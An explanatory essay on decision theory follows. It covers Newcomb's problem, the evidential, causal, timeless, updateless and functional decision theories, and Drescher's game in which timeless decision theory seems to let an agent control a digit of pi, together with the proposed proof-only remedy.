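# How agents should treat logical dependence between their decisions and mathematical facts

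## How can a decision be tied to a mathematical fact?

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose, given its beliefs about the world and its preferences among outcomes. Under most of its rules, the agent works out what would follow from each available act, weights the value of each possible outcome by its probability, and takes the act with the highest total. The rules differ in how they define "would follow".

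One version of that disagreement concerns mathematics. If an agent is a deterministic computer program, its program determines what it will choose in a given situation, so its choice is a mathematical fact, like the sum of two numbers. Other mathematical facts may be logically connected to it. When the agent considers choosing differently, which of those facts should it imagine as different too? Around 2009 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, was working on a theory in which an agent treats its choice as fixing the output of a computation. In 2010 the computer scientist Gary Drescher described a game in which that theory seems to give the agent control over a digit of pi.

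### Newcomb's problem

This literature starts from a puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent faces two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only box B ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). Earlier, a predictor studied the agent and put the million in box B if and only if it predicted that the agent would take only box B. In the version in *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares 2017), the predictor has been right 99% of the time. The predictor has now left, and nothing the agent does can change what the boxes hold.

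| Payoff in dollars | Box B full | Box B empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take box B only | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| Take both boxes | 1,001,000 | 1,000 |

In either column, taking both boxes pays $1,000 more than taking one. But people who take both nearly always leave with $1,000, while those who take only one nearly always leave with $1 million.

*Good and Real* (Drescher, 2006) introduced a stranger variant in which box B is also transparent. This creates a difficulty for the predictor, because the agent's choice may depend on what it sees in the box, and so on what the predictor has done. In the talk *Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation*, Drescher (2009) explained how his rule avoids this difficulty. The predictor simulates the agent looking at a full box B, and fills the real one if the simulated agent takes only that box, but leaves it empty if the simulated agent takes both. The prediction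 therefore concerns only what the agent would do on seeing the million, so an agent that sees an empty box can choose either way without proving the predictor wrong.

Drescher held that an agent who sees the million should still leave the thousand. He admitted that this advice was "shockingly counter-intuitive" and that a short talk could not establish it, but he noted that people who reject it never get to see the million. Yudkowsky and Soares add a comparison with a puzzle of Derek Parfit's. A driver finds a traveller dying in the desert and will rescue him only if she foresees that he will pay her $1,000 once he is safe in the city. Many people think that the traveller should pay, even though by then he has nothing more to gain. Like the transparent boxes, this puzzle involves a small sacrifice that comes after the benefit and that the benefactor had to foresee. Someone who would pay the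 driver but take both boxes should therefore explain why the two cases differ.

### What the two standard theories recommend

Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the rule of choosing the act that would be the best news. After observing *x*, an EDT agent picks the act *a* that maximizes

$$\sum_o P(o \mid x, a)\, U(o)$$

where *o* runs over the possible outcomes, *U* is their value to the agent, and *P* is ordinary conditional probability. In Newcomb's problem, learning that one had taken a single box would make it 99% likely that the box is full, so one-boxing is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. (Yudkowsky and Soares print $999,000 at this step, a slip; the same sum comes out right later in their paper.) Two-boxing is worth 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. The EDT agent takes one box.

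Causal decision theory (CDT) is the rule of choosing the act with the best expected effects. The formula differs in one place:

$$\sum_o P(o \mid do(a), x)\, U(o)$$

The operator *do* means that the agent imagines setting its act to *a* and changes only what that act causes. The act has no effect on the contents of box B, so the agent uses the same probability *p* of a full box for both options. One-boxing is worth *p* × $1,000,000, and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more for every value of *p*. The CDT agent therefore takes both boxes, and since the predictor can follow this reasoning too, the agent usually finds box B empty.

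When both boxes are transparent, EDT and CDT agents both take the two boxes. Under either theory, an agent who sees $1,000,000 in one box compares $1,001,000 for taking both with $1,000,000 for taking only that one. The predictor simulates the agent, sees that it would take both, and leaves that box empty, so the real agent gets $1,000.

Defenders of CDT answer that the predictor is rewarding irrationality, and that a rational agent in such a game is merely unlucky. Someone could indeed design a game to favour any rule, such as taking whichever act comes first in the alphabet. But Yudkowsky and Soares reply that Newcomb's predictor responds only to what an agent will do, not to how it decides, so any agent can get the million by predictably taking one box. A CDT agent would also bind itself to one-boxing before the prediction if it could, because the commitment would cause the predictor to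 fill the box. These arguments will not persuade someone who defines a rational act as the one with the best effects, but they explain why some researchers wanted a theory on which agents take one box without committing in advance.

EDT already gives that answer, and the usual reason to look further is the smoking lesion problem. In an imaginary world, smoking is harmless, but a lesion makes people love smoking and almost always gives them a fatal cancer. The numbers are the same as in Newcomb's problem, with different labels. The EDT agent refrains from smoking because smoking would be evidence that it has the lesion, even though it cannot affect the lesion. Yudkowsky and Soares think the example is badly confused, because nobody in a population of EDT agents would smoke, so smoking and the lesion would not be correlated. They still use it to describe the account they want, in which the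 prediction varies with the agent's choice and the lesion does not.

### The choice of a program

Drescher's talk argues that choosing has a point even for a deterministic agent, whose choice is fixed in advance. Its example is a creature in a virtual world that runs on a deterministic program. The creature has fruit on one side and a cliff on the other, and the program already determines which way it will go. It goes towards the fruit because part of the program works out what would happen on each side and selects the better one. On this view, choosing is a kind of computation, like adding up a list of numbers, which is worth doing even though the correct total is already fixed.

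Drescher then extended this idea by defining a property of the universe's state at a given moment. A state has the property if the laws of physics lead from it to his right hand being up a billion years later. In a deterministic universe, if he wants the state of a billion years ago to have had this property, he need only raise his hand. Doing so does not change the past or, in the ordinary sense, cause it to have had the property. But if he cared about the property and kept his hand down because the past can't be changed, he would give up something he could have had.

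With a program, the tie between choice and fact is tighter. Here is an agent for Newcomb's problem in three lines of the programming language Python:

```
def choose():
    value = {"one box": 990000, "both boxes": 11000}
    return max(value, key=value.get)
```

The middle line lists the two options and their values, and the last line returns the option with the higher value. Anyone can work out by hand that `choose()` returns "one box". This is a mathematical truth, like 6,288 + 1,048 = 7,336, the sum Yudkowsky and Soares use for comparison. If a more reflective agent that decides using this function asks what would happen if `choose()` returned "both boxes", it is supposing something that would be false however the physical world were arranged. Philosophers call a conditional with an impossible "if" part a counterpossible, and they dispute whether such conditionals have definite truth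 values.

Physical determinism rules out a different act only if the laws and the past stay the same, as a reader pointed out in a comment on the transcript of Drescher's talk. Given a different past, the agent could have acted differently. A function with no inputs has no past to vary, so it is impossible for it to return a different output. Asking what would happen if it ran some other program doesn't help the agent either. Yudkowsky and Soares reject this approach because the predictor studied the program the agent actually has. To keep the prediction matched to the act, the agent would have to imagine the predictor forecasting as though the actual program had returned the other program's answer, which is again impossible.

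Such suppositions are workable in practice because reasoners don't know most mathematical facts. For example, the definition of pi fixes the digit in its 10⁵⁰th decimal place, but nobody has computed that digit. A person who knows the definition and had to bet on the digit would sensibly give each of the ten possibilities a probability of one tenth. Logical uncertainty is this state of not knowing a mathematical fact because one has not computed or proved it.

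Some statisticians object to assigning probabilities to mathematical facts, since a digit of pi or the product of two numbers is a constant, not a random quantity. Yudkowsky (2010), in *Timeless Decision Theory*, answers with a pair of gambles. Someone who has not done the multiplication is told that 678 × 987 is either 669,186 or 669,168. He must choose between being shot if the answer is 669,186 and being shot unless a fair coin lands heads four times in a row. A sensible person chooses the first gamble. Enough choices of this sort could show that he treats each answer as having a probability close to one half, whether or not he would call it a probability. The argument shows that an agent needs numbers like these to make decisions, but Yudkowsky leaves open how to find them.

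### Causal graphs and the two calculators

To say which things should vary with a choice, an agent needs a map of what depends on what. The tool that Yudkowsky took up is the causal graph, as the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed it. The variables appear as nodes, and an arrow runs from each cause to its direct effect. In a standard example the season influences both the rain and the lawn sprinkler, rain and sprinkler make the pavement wet, and a wet pavement is slippery. Writing *S*, *R*, *K*, *W* and *L* for season, rain, sprinkler, wetness and slipperiness, the arrows allow one to break the joint probability into a product in which each variable needs only its direct causes:

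$$P(S,R,K,W,L) = P(S)\,P(R \mid S)\,P(K \mid S)\,P(W \mid R,K)\,P(L \mid W)$$

The graph lets us distinguish observing a variable from setting it. Seeing a wet pavement should make someone think rain more likely, but emptying a bucket over it should not. To represent the bucket, we delete the arrows leading into *W*, which removes the factor *P*(*W* | *R*, *K*), and set *W* to "wet" in the remaining factors. This changes the probability that the pavement is slippery, but not the probabilities for the season, the rain or the sprinkler. The operation is called an intervention, and *do* denotes it in the CDT formula. In a graph of Newcomb's problem, the agent's earlier state of mind causes both its act and the prediction. Intervening on the act removes the arrow from that state of mind to the act, so it doesn't change the probabilities for what the box contains.

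In a properly drawn graph of this kind, any correlation between two things that do not affect each other must disappear once one knows all their common causes. For example, suppose someone rolls a die, writes the number on two slips of paper, and sends them in sealed envelopes to helpers in Mongolia and on Neptune. Each helper rolls another die and adds the result to the number on the slip. The two sums correlate, but for someone who has looked inside the envelopes, one sum gives no further information about the other. Knowledge of the common cause "screens off" each effect from the other.

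Yudkowsky's post *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* describes a case in which two events remain correlated even after an observer has accounted for every physical common cause. Two calculators, one on Mars and one on Venus, are about to compute 123 × 456. The observer knows the exact initial condition of both machines but has not done the multiplication. By the rule about common causes, learning what one display shows should not change the observer's expectations about the other. Yet on learning that the Mars display shows 56,088, the observer can infer that the Venus display shows the same number before any light could pass between the planets, since the inference doesn't require a signal. To account for this correlation, Yudkowsky adds a node to the causal graph for the result of the multiplication and draws an arrow from it to each display.

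Yudkowsky's later paper quantifies the failure, with the calculators now in Mongolia and on Neptune. Both compute 678 × 987, and the candidate answers are again 669,186 and 669,168, each at 50%. In a graph without the extra node, the displays are independent once one has inspected the machines, so the chance that both show 669,186 is 25%, and the chance that they disagree is 50%. Anyone who believed this graph should be willing to pay up to $25 for a ticket that wins $100 if the Mongolian display shows 669,186 and the Neptunian one 669,168. Yudkowsky remarks that a sane person would not give ten cents for it. With the node included, the chance that both show 669,186 is 50%, and the displays disagree only if a machine is broken.

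A reasoner cannot observe the new node directly, but learns about it from things downstream of it, such as a calculator's display or figures on paper. If two calculators show 56,088 and a third shows 56,086, the reasoner concludes that the third is faulty. Yudkowsky extends this to mental arithmetic, which is also a physical process that the reasoner trusts to track the computation. Working out a product and reading it off a screen therefore provide the same kind of evidence, and much of the later dispute depends on this point. Yudkowsky claims that uncertainty about computations obeys the same rules of dependence and screening off as uncertainty about causes, so a graph should represent both in the same way. He says he does not believe that abstract products act on the world to light up displays.

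### Setting the output of one's own algorithm

An agent's decision process is also a computation, so it can have its own node. The agent's act depends on that node, and so does any accurate forecast of the act. The theories that follow all start from this observation.

**Timeless decision theory (TDT)** is Yudkowsky's original proposal. *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* summarizes it as choosing "as though controlling the logical output of the abstract computation you implement". The agent draws a causal graph that includes nodes for computations. It takes as given the known starting state of its decision process, which screens off earlier influences on the decision. Then, for each possible act, it sets the node for its own computation's output to that act and traces the effects through the graph. In Newcomb's problem, setting this output node to "one box" changes both the act and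 the prediction, so the agent takes one box. TDT holds fixed everything not downstream of the output node. In the smoking case that includes the lesion, so the agent smokes.

**Updateless decision theory (UDT)**, which Wei Dai put forward in 2009, changes what the agent chooses between. A UDT agent ranks whole policies, meaning complete plans that assign an act to every possible observation, and takes the policy that is best by the beliefs it started with. It holds those starting beliefs fixed. An observation only tells the agent which line of the plan to carry out, and does not strike any possibility off the books before the comparison. With transparent boxes and a predictor that is right 99% of the time, there are four plans to compare:

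| On seeing box B full | On seeing box B empty | Expected payoff in dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Take B only | Take both | 990,010 |
| Take B only | Take B only | 990,000 |
| Take both | Take both | 11,000 |
| Take both | Take B only | 10,010 |

The plan in the top row wins, and a UDT agent that sees the million leaves the thousand behind.

**Functional decision theory (FDT)** is the later formulation, and the name now often covers the whole family. Yudkowsky and Soares write it as a variation on the CDT formula. Given beliefs *P*, a graph *G* of what depends on what, and an observation *x*, the agent picks the act *a* that maximizes

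$$\sum_o P\big(o \mid do(\mathrm{FDT}(P,G,x) = a)\big)\, U(o)$$

FDT intervenes on the output of the decision function for the input *x*, whereas CDT intervenes on the physical act. The two theories also treat observations differently. On seeing a full box, a CDT agent revises its probabilities, while an FDT agent switches to the node for "what this function returns on seeing a full box" and considers both settings of that node. If the setting is "both boxes", the predictor will most likely have foreseen it and left the box empty. The agent therefore compares roughly $990,000 for taking one box with $11,000 for taking both, and takes the one box even though it can see the million. The same reasoning answers a natural objection to one-boxing in the original problem, which is that an FDT agent can be nearly certain that it will take one box, and hence that the box is full, so it should take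 the extra thousand too. To imagine itself taking both, the agent must imagine its function returning something else, and in that case the box is probably empty.

FDT holds fixed everything that does not depend on the function's output. Yudkowsky and Soares call this relation subjunctive dependence and count causal dependence as one case of it. The case that matters for mathematics is logical dependence, in which another mathematical fact counts as changing when the agent supposes a different output of its own algorithm. The formula represents all these relations in the graph *G*, which the agent must have before it can begin, so the arrows between mathematical facts must come from outside the formula. Pearl worked out how to recover a causal graph from observation and experiment. Nobody has done the same for subjunctive dependence, and Yudkowsky and Soares describe this as perhaps the largest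 open problem for their theory. *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* had already acknowledged this gap, listing among its loose ends computations that depend on other computations and computations that reason about others without running them.

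## How can a game make an agent treat a digit of pi as under its control?

Timeless decision theory tells an agent to recalculate every computation that depends on its own, so the agent needs a test for which computations those are. Drescher asked Yudkowsky for one by email, then published the answer on the forum LessWrong in *A problem with Timeless Decision Theory (TDT)* (4 February 2010), along with a game in which he thought the test failed.

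### Dependence as inference

Under Yudkowsky's definition, a computation *D* depends on the agent's decision computation *C* if, in at least some cases, the agent can infer something new about *D*'s output by supposing that *C* has a particular output. In the simplest case, the agent can infer *D*'s exact output from each possible output of *C*. Yudkowsky suggested that the theory might fall back on probabilities for *D* when the agent can infer only partial information.

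The two calculators pass this test, because anyone who supposes that one will show 56,088 can infer that the other will too. A predictor's simulation of the agent also passes, as TDT's answer to Newcomb's problem requires.

What counts as "new" depends on what the agent already knows, and the agent considers only outputs it has not yet ruled out. The definition needs this restriction because anything follows from a supposition that contradicts what one knows. Yudkowsky illustrated this with the Taniyama conjecture, a claim about elliptic curves. Mathematicians proved that the conjecture implied Fermat's Last Theorem before they knew whether the conjecture was true, and they treated this as a real connection. Nobody treats "2 = 1 implies Fermat's Last Theorem" that way, although it is just as valid. Yudkowsky called this kind of reasoning with limited computing power a huge unsolved problem,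 and his definition assumes that the agent can somehow do it.

In making the inference, the agent may under this definition combine the supposed output with anything it knows, including things it has just seen, and Drescher's game depends on this.

### The game

The game is a version of the transparent-boxes problem. Box A holds $1,000, and the agent can see what is in box B. The predictor has two modules:

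- *D* is an infallible simulator. Its output is true if the agent would take only box B on seeing $1,000,000 in it.
- *E* computes whether one particular digit of pi is zero. The predictor picks the position of the digit at random from among ridiculously large numbers and tells the agent which position it picked. The agent cannot compute the digit, so it gives a probability of 0.1 to its being zero.

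The predictor puts the million in box B if exactly one of *D* and *E* is true. Logicians call this relation "exclusive or" and write it *D* ⊕ *E*. It gives four cases:

| | Digit is zero (*E* true) | Digit is not zero (*E* false) |
|---|---|---|
| Agent would take only a full box B (*D* true) | Box B empty | Box B full |
| Agent would take both boxes on seeing B full (*D* false) | Box B full | Box B empty |

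The agent now looks at box B and sees the million. Let *C* be true if the agent's algorithm, given this sight, returns "take only box B". The agent can then reason as follows:

1. The simulator is infallible, so *D* is true exactly when *C* is true.
2. Box B is full exactly when *D* ⊕ *E* is true.
3. Box B is full, so exactly one of *D* and *E* is true.
4. By steps 1 and 3, *E* is true exactly when *C* is false.
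5. So if *C* returns "take only box B", the digit is not zero, and if *C* returns "take both", the digit is zero.

Step 5 meets the simplest version of Yudkowsky's test, since each choice lets the agent infer the exact output of *E*. The digit therefore depends on the choice by the definition, and TDT requires the agent to recalculate it along with the simulation. When the agent supposes that it takes only box B, it imagines that the simulator predicted this, the digit is not zero, and box B is full. When it supposes that it takes both boxes, it imagines that the simulator predicted that, the digit is zero, and box B is still full. Box B contains the million in both cases, so taking both boxes pays $1,000 more.

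Drescher also gave the agent a strong wish for the digit to be zero. TDT would then recommend taking both boxes to make the digit zero, which he considered plainly wrong because nobody has any choice about a digit of pi. But the agent would wrongly take both boxes even without this wish, because the extra $1,000 is enough motive if it treats the digit as free to vary.

Without the digit, the agent would reach the opposite conclusion. In the ordinary transparent-boxes game, supposing that it takes both boxes changes the simulation, which leaves the box empty. Here the agent can suppose that the digit changes too, which keeps the box full. The five steps don't use the probability of 0.1, so they would still work if *E* had a probability of one in a billion. The game would then be almost identical to the ordinary one, and agents that took both boxes would almost never find the million. An agent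 that did see it would still infer, by the same steps, that its choice determined *E*.

The simulator doesn't have to be infallible either. Suppose that it is right 99% of the time, whichever way the agent chooses. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that the digit is zero, given a full box and each choice:

$$P(E \mid \text{full, both}) = \frac{0.1 \times 0.99}{0.1 \times 0.99 + 0.9 \times 0.01} \approx 0.92$$

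$$P(E \mid \text{full, only B}) = \frac{0.1 \times 0.01}{0.1 \times 0.01 + 0.9 \times 0.99} \approx 0.001$$

This is the untidy kind of dependence, which Yudkowsky proposed to handle with probabilities. An agent that treated these figures as effects of its choice would believe it could raise the chance of a zero from about one in a thousand to more than nine in ten.

### What each policy is worth

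One way to judge the two choices is to compare complete policies before the agent has seen anything. With the infallible simulator, the payoffs in dollars are:

| If box B is full | If box B is empty | Payoff if the digit is zero | Payoff if it is not | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take B only | Take both | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 900,100 |
| Take B only | Take B only | 0 | 1,000,000 | 900,000 |
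| Take both | Take both | 1,001,000 | 1,000 | 101,000 |
| Take both | Take B only | 1,001,000 | 0 | 100,100 |

For example, an agent with the first policy makes *D* true. Nine times in ten the digit is not zero, and the agent takes the million. One time in ten the digit is zero, so box B is empty and the agent collects the $1,000 from box A. The expected payoff is 0.9 × $1,000,000 + 0.1 × $1,000 = $900,100. An agent that always takes both boxes makes *D* false, so it finds the million only when the digit is zero. Its expected payoff is 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000.

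A strong preference about the digit doesn't change how the policies compare. In the discussion under *A problem with Timeless Decision Theory (TDT)*, Wei Dai modelled that preference as a bonus of $1 billion if the digit is zero. This adds $100 million to the expected payoff of every policy in the table, because the digit is zero one time in ten whatever the agent would do. The agent that takes both boxes to make the digit zero gives up $799,100 on average without making a zero any more likely.

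Drescher made the same point by imagining many trials, each with a different agent and a different position in pi. The digit is zero for about a tenth of the agents that take both boxes and about a tenth of those that take one. But about 90% of the agents that would take only a full box B get the million, compared with 10% of those that would take both. He acknowledged that the game is meant to happen only once, and used the trials to help estimate what would probably happen in a single game if the agent chose differently.

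Someone who could bind himself to a policy before the game would therefore choose the first row. Many people find this kind of argument persuasive even if they reject evidential decision theory (EDT). The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz recalls that when he taught Newcomb's problem to undergraduates, few of the one-boxers were following EDT. They pointed to the benefits of committing to one box, and after some discussion many agreed that their reasoning also applied when both boxes were transparent.

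### The price of fish

The same derivation works for any fact with two possible values, such as whether fish costs more than $10 a kilo today. Suppose an agent is about to choose between two doors. Someone simulates the agent, checks the price of fish, and lights a lamp if either the agent will go left or fish is expensive, but not both. If the agent sees the lamp lit, it can infer that fish is cheap if it goes left and expensive if it goes right. If the lamp is dark, the same inference works with the doors swapped. An agent that wanted cheap fish and treated every such inference as dependence would choose its door to try to lower the price.

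Yudkowsky accepted this consequence. He wrote that unless the theory included some restriction, the agent's decision would be correlated with the price of fish and whether it was raining outside, "via the magic of xor". His definition concerned only computations, and in an ordinary causal graph the weather is not downstream of the agent's choice. But Drescher pointed out in the same discussion that the whole universe can be regarded as a computer computing its own future. On that view, the rain and the price of fish are also outputs of a computation, so the definition applies to them.

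The exclusive-or links the agent's decision to the digit as tightly as possible, but looser rules also link them. Suppose that the predictor filled box B if at least one of *D* and *E* was true. An agent that saw the million and supposed that it would take both boxes could infer that the digit was zero. If it supposed that it would take only box B, it would learn nothing about the digit and would keep its probability of 0.1. This is enough for dependence, because the definition requires a new inference only "in at least some cases". The predictor could also announce the link directly. One commenter imagined a predictor telling the agent that its answer will match some distant digit of pi, and remarked that this doesn't allow the agent to choose the digit.

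Yudkowsky's reply to Drescher included another game with the same structure. An agent must pick red or green. The predictor tells it that a simulation of it, given this same information, picked the wrong colour and was shot. Whichever colour the agent leans towards, it infers that the other is correct, so the correct colour seems to change whenever the agent changes its mind.

This can happen without any lies. Suppose a coin toss has already settled the correct colour. The predictor simulates the agent hearing the bad news, and gives the real agent the news only if the simulated one then picks wrongly. An agent that would answer "red" hears the news only when green is correct, and one that would answer "green" hears it only when red is correct. Each hears it in half of all games, and is wrong whenever it does. The agent's disposition determines which games it hears the news in, but has no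 effect on the coin.

Yudkowsky thought this problem was, and should remain, unsolvable in the sense that the agent loses whatever it does. Drescher replied that a decision theory could still handle it, since both colours have the same low value, so the agent may as well toss a coin. They agreed about the outcome, but Yudkowsky still saw a difficulty for TDT. The agent should be able to hold the correct colour constant, as a background fact, while it compares its options, but its inference about that colour changes as soon as it considers a different option.

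### Is the game coherent?

Several readers suspected that the problem arose because the game was impossible. One of them considered an agent that takes both boxes if box B is full and only box B if it is empty. If the contents of the box must match the agent's choice, the predictor cannot fill it correctly. The predictor seems able to do so if the digit of pi has one value, but if it has the other, the game would be contradictory again.

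Drescher's rule that the predictor tests only the response to a full box already answers this objection. *Thoughts on the transparent Newcomb's problem* calls the agent in the objection a "rebel" and lists the definite result that it and three other types of agent each get when the predictor runs a single simulation. The results are still definite when the digit is added, because the policy sets *D*, pi sets *E*, and together they determine whether the box is full. Drescher left his rule out of the first version of his post, which may explain why people kept raising the objection.

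Another reader argued that the simulator would run forever, because the agent's choice depends on what is in the box, the contents depend on the simulator, and the simulator has to run the agent. The same rule prevents this infinite loop, since the simulator can show the simulated agent a full box without first computing its own result.

In Drescher's game, a full box means only that exactly one of *D* and *E* is true. If the digit is zero and the simulator correctly predicts that the agent will take both boxes, the predictor follows its rule by filling the box. The objection that an agent proves the predictor wrong by seeing the million and taking both boxes applies to the ordinary game, where a full box means that the predictor expects the agent to take only that box.

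The predictor picks a position in pi at random from those too far along for the agent to compute, so the agent's choice doesn't affect which digit is used. This rules out the proposal that the agent controls which digit the predictor picks rather than the digit's value.

### The case for taking both boxes

Some readers accepted that the game was coherent and thought that TDT should take both boxes. One of them replaced the digit with a green light that flashes if *E* is true. The agent has no interest in pi but badly wants to see the flash, and it has the million in front of it. The light is certain to flash if the agent takes both boxes and certain to stay dark if it takes only box B, so this reader saw no reason for it to take only box B.

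Drescher answered that if the agent took both boxes, box B would probably have been empty. This is an odd thing to tell someone who is looking at a full box, though he would say the same in the ordinary transparent game. The defenders had a good reply. An agent can't hope to take both boxes and get the million in the ordinary game, because no agent ever does, but some agents do in the game with the digit. Those agents see the light flash and get $1,001,000, more than anyone else. Every agent that sees the million and takes both boxes is in this group, so the defenders saw no reason not to join it.

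The defenders are right about the evidence. If an agent sees a full box and learns that it is going to take both, it should conclude that the digit is zero. But this doesn't show that taking both boxes is a way of getting a zero. Suppose that 1,000 agents with each disposition play the game, and that a tenth of each group get a digit of zero:

| | See a full box | See an empty box |
|---|---|---|
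| Would take only a full box B | 900 agents, none with a zero | 100 agents, all with a zero |
| Would take both boxes | 100 agents, all with a zero | 900 agents, none with a zero |

In each group, 100 agents have the digit zero. The winners are the 100 agents in the second row who see a full box, and the predictor's rule selected them by their digits. If one of them had been disposed to take only box B, its digit would still have been zero and its box would have been empty. If one of the 900 agents that took a single full box had been disposed to take both, its digit would still not have been zero, so it would have found an empty box and could not have joined the winners.

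This argument holds the digit fixed and lets the contents of the box vary, and a defender might ask why it shouldn't do the reverse. Someone who holds the full box fixed has to vary either the simulation's agreement with the choice or the digit. Causal decision theory (CDT) varies the agreement. As in the ordinary transparent game, a CDT agent takes both boxes because the money is there. It doesn't suppose that it controls either the past prediction or the digit, and it won't give up anything else to get a zero.

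The defence of taking both boxes is therefore more credible as a defence of CDT than of TDT. In the ordinary game, an advocate of TDT has already agreed to imagine that the visible million is gone. If she insists on keeping it in place once a random digit is mixed in, she must explain why the digit should make a difference, and the only explanation available is the inference Drescher objected to.

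Another commenter thought the puzzle disappeared for anyone who had committed to taking one box. Such an agent knows that it will take only box B, infers from the full box that the digit is not zero, and leaves with $1,000,000. This correctly describes that agent's game but doesn't explain how TDT, as Yudkowsky defines it, could recommend being that agent once the million is visible.

### Whether the trouble is in the word or the graph

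One reader thought the whole dispute was about the word "dependent". In Yudkowsky's sense, the digit depends on the choice because the choice provides information about it. By that standard, she wrote, the acidity of water depends on a litmus test, since the result lets us infer the acidity. This sounds absurd only to someone who takes "depends on" in the sense that an egg's breaking depends on somebody dropping it.

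The comparison is apt, but it counts against the definition. A chemist can call the relation whatever he likes as long as he doesn't try to make the water less acidic by choosing a different test result. But TDT uses the relation to decide which computations the agent should recalculate when it compares its options, so renaming the relation wouldn't change the agent's choice. As Drescher replied, "depends on" is a technical term here for a test that the algorithm performs, and this test leads the agent to take the wrong number of boxes.

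A reader who had drawn the causal graph raised a more promising objection. In the graph, arrows run from the simulation and from the digit to the contents of the box. Setting the agent's choice changes the simulation, and through it the box, but getting from the box to the digit would require following an arrow backwards. EDT would allow that, and TDT was supposed to forbid it. The lawn sprinkler example shows why this matters. Once someone knows the season and has seen that the pavement is wet, learning that the sprinkler was on makes it less likely that it rained, because the sprinkler already explains the water, but turning on a sprinkler does not prevent rain.

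Drescher answered that the link from the choice to the digit was separate from the causal arrows. The agent found it by applying the definition of logical dependence, and TDT then required the agent to change the digit directly. The graph could keep the agent from treating the digit as under its control only if TDT stopped the agent from adding this link.

Yudkowsky conceded that this part of the theory was unfinished. He wanted the agent to treat *D* ⊕ *E* as a consequence of *D* and *E*, so that a different choice would change the contents of the box but not the digit. But logic alone gives no reason to prefer this arrangement. Causation has a direction, since an earthquake sets off a burglar alarm and not the reverse, but an agent that knows exactly one of *D* and *E* is true can infer either from the other equally well. Yudkowsky also noted that *D* is ultimately as constant as *E* or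 *D* ⊕ *E*, so supposing any of them to be different makes the agent's picture of the world equally inconsistent. The remedy he favoured started from the fact that the agent had looked into a box, rather than done mathematics, to learn that exactly one of *D* and *E* was true.

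## Does it help to admit only links found by mathematical reasoning?

In the discussion under *A problem with Timeless Decision Theory (TDT)*, Yudkowsky's preferred remedy for Drescher's game was to treat what an agent learns by observation differently from what it works out by mathematics. The simplest form of this idea is the proof-only rule, which lets an agent infer that one computation depends on another only by mathematical reasoning, not from physical clues.

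To state the rule exactly, divide the agent's knowledge into two parts. *M* contains the definitions of the programs it is thinking about and everything it has derived from them. *O* contains everything it has observed, including what others have told it. Under Yudkowsky's original definition, *E* depends on the agent's decision computation *C* if, for at least some possible output *c*,

$$M \cup O \cup \{C = c\} \vdash E = e$$

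where ⊢ means "proves", and the agent could not prove the value of *E* without the supposition. The proof-only rule leaves out *O*:

$$M \cup \{C = c\} \vdash E = e$$

Under this rule, an agent still learns by observation which machines exist and what they compute, so it needs *O* to draw the arrow from the simulation to the contents of the box. The rule limits only which other computations a supposed output of *C* can change.

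### Two versions of the rule

One commenter proposed an outright ban on passing from one mathematical fact to another through a physical one. He traced Drescher's problem to the backward step from the money in the box to the digit of pi. Under his ban, the agent would proceed as follows:

1. Suppose an output for its own algorithm.
2. Work out by proof what this implies for other computations, stopping once the inferences are no longer simple.
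3. Add the resulting facts to the causal graph.
4. Trace their physical effects forwards, as causal decision theory (CDT) does.

Yudkowsky's version is narrower. In reply to a question from Drescher, he said that the agent could infer a mathematical fact from a physical sign of it. He wanted to set aside only observations of things that the agent's pending decision helps to determine. If an observed fact *F* depends on both that decision and something else, *E*, the agent should draw arrows to *F* from both. When it supposes a different decision, *F* changes and *E* stays the same.

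### Drescher's game under the rule

The agent can prove that *D* is true exactly when *C* returns "take only box B", because *D* is defined as a simulation of *C*. But the agent can't prove anything about the digit. The statement that exactly one of *D* and *E* is true came from looking into the box, so it belongs to *O*, and the derivation that tied the digit to the choice no longer has its third step.

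The agent therefore leaves the digit's probability at 0.1 whichever output it supposes. If it supposes "take only box B", *D* is true and the box is probably full. If it supposes "take both", *D* is false and the box is probably empty. As with complete policies, the expected payoff is about $900,000 for taking only box B and $101,000 for taking both, so the agent takes only box B. Strongly wanting the digit to be zero makes no difference. Under this rule, the agent also treats the price of fish as independent of its choice between two doors, since nobody can derive that price from the agent's program.

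This calculation uses the agent's probability for the digit before it looked, and neither version of the rule requires that. Seeing a full box is evidence about the digit if the agent already had some idea of what it would do. Let *q* be the probability it gave in advance to being an agent that takes only a full box B. Then

$$P(E \mid \text{full}) = \frac{0.1\,(1-q)}{0.1\,(1-q) + 0.9\,q}$$

With *q* at one half, the probability of a zero is still 0.1 after the agent sees the full box. But if the agent was 99% sure that it would take both boxes, seeing the full box raises that probability to about 0.92. If the agent keeps this probability fixed while it compares its options, it values taking both boxes at about $918,000 and taking only box B at about $83,000, so it takes both, as it expected to. The switch to taking both boxes happens when *q* falls below roughly one tenth. So the rule restores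 one-boxing only for an agent that uses its earlier probability for the digit or did not begin by expecting to take both boxes. Functional decision theory (FDT) meets the first condition by construction, because its formula uses the beliefs the agent held before it saw the box.

### Agent X

Yudkowsky thought his version looked somewhat ad hoc, but he found that it also solved a problem he had not designed it for. The problem concerns the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each cooperate or defect. Suppose each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 points and the cooperator gets 0. Each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection.

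The predictor truthfully tells the agent that its opponent, Agent X, makes the same decision as the agent. By the original definition, X's move depends on the agent's, because supposing "cooperate" lets the agent infer that X cooperates. The agent expects 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, so it cooperates. But X may be a piece of paper with "Defect" written on it, which the agent cannot influence. The predictor could have simulated the agent, seen it defect, and noticed that this matched the paper.

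The agent learned of the match from an announcement, so under the proof-only rule it holds X's move fixed and defects. If the agent can instead read X's program and prove that it returns the same output as its own, without yet knowing what that output is, then the link belongs to *M* and the agent should cooperate. Yudkowsky stated the underlying principle that a decision controls X only if the agent came to know of the correlation "in a way that doesn't involve anyone already computing" that decision.

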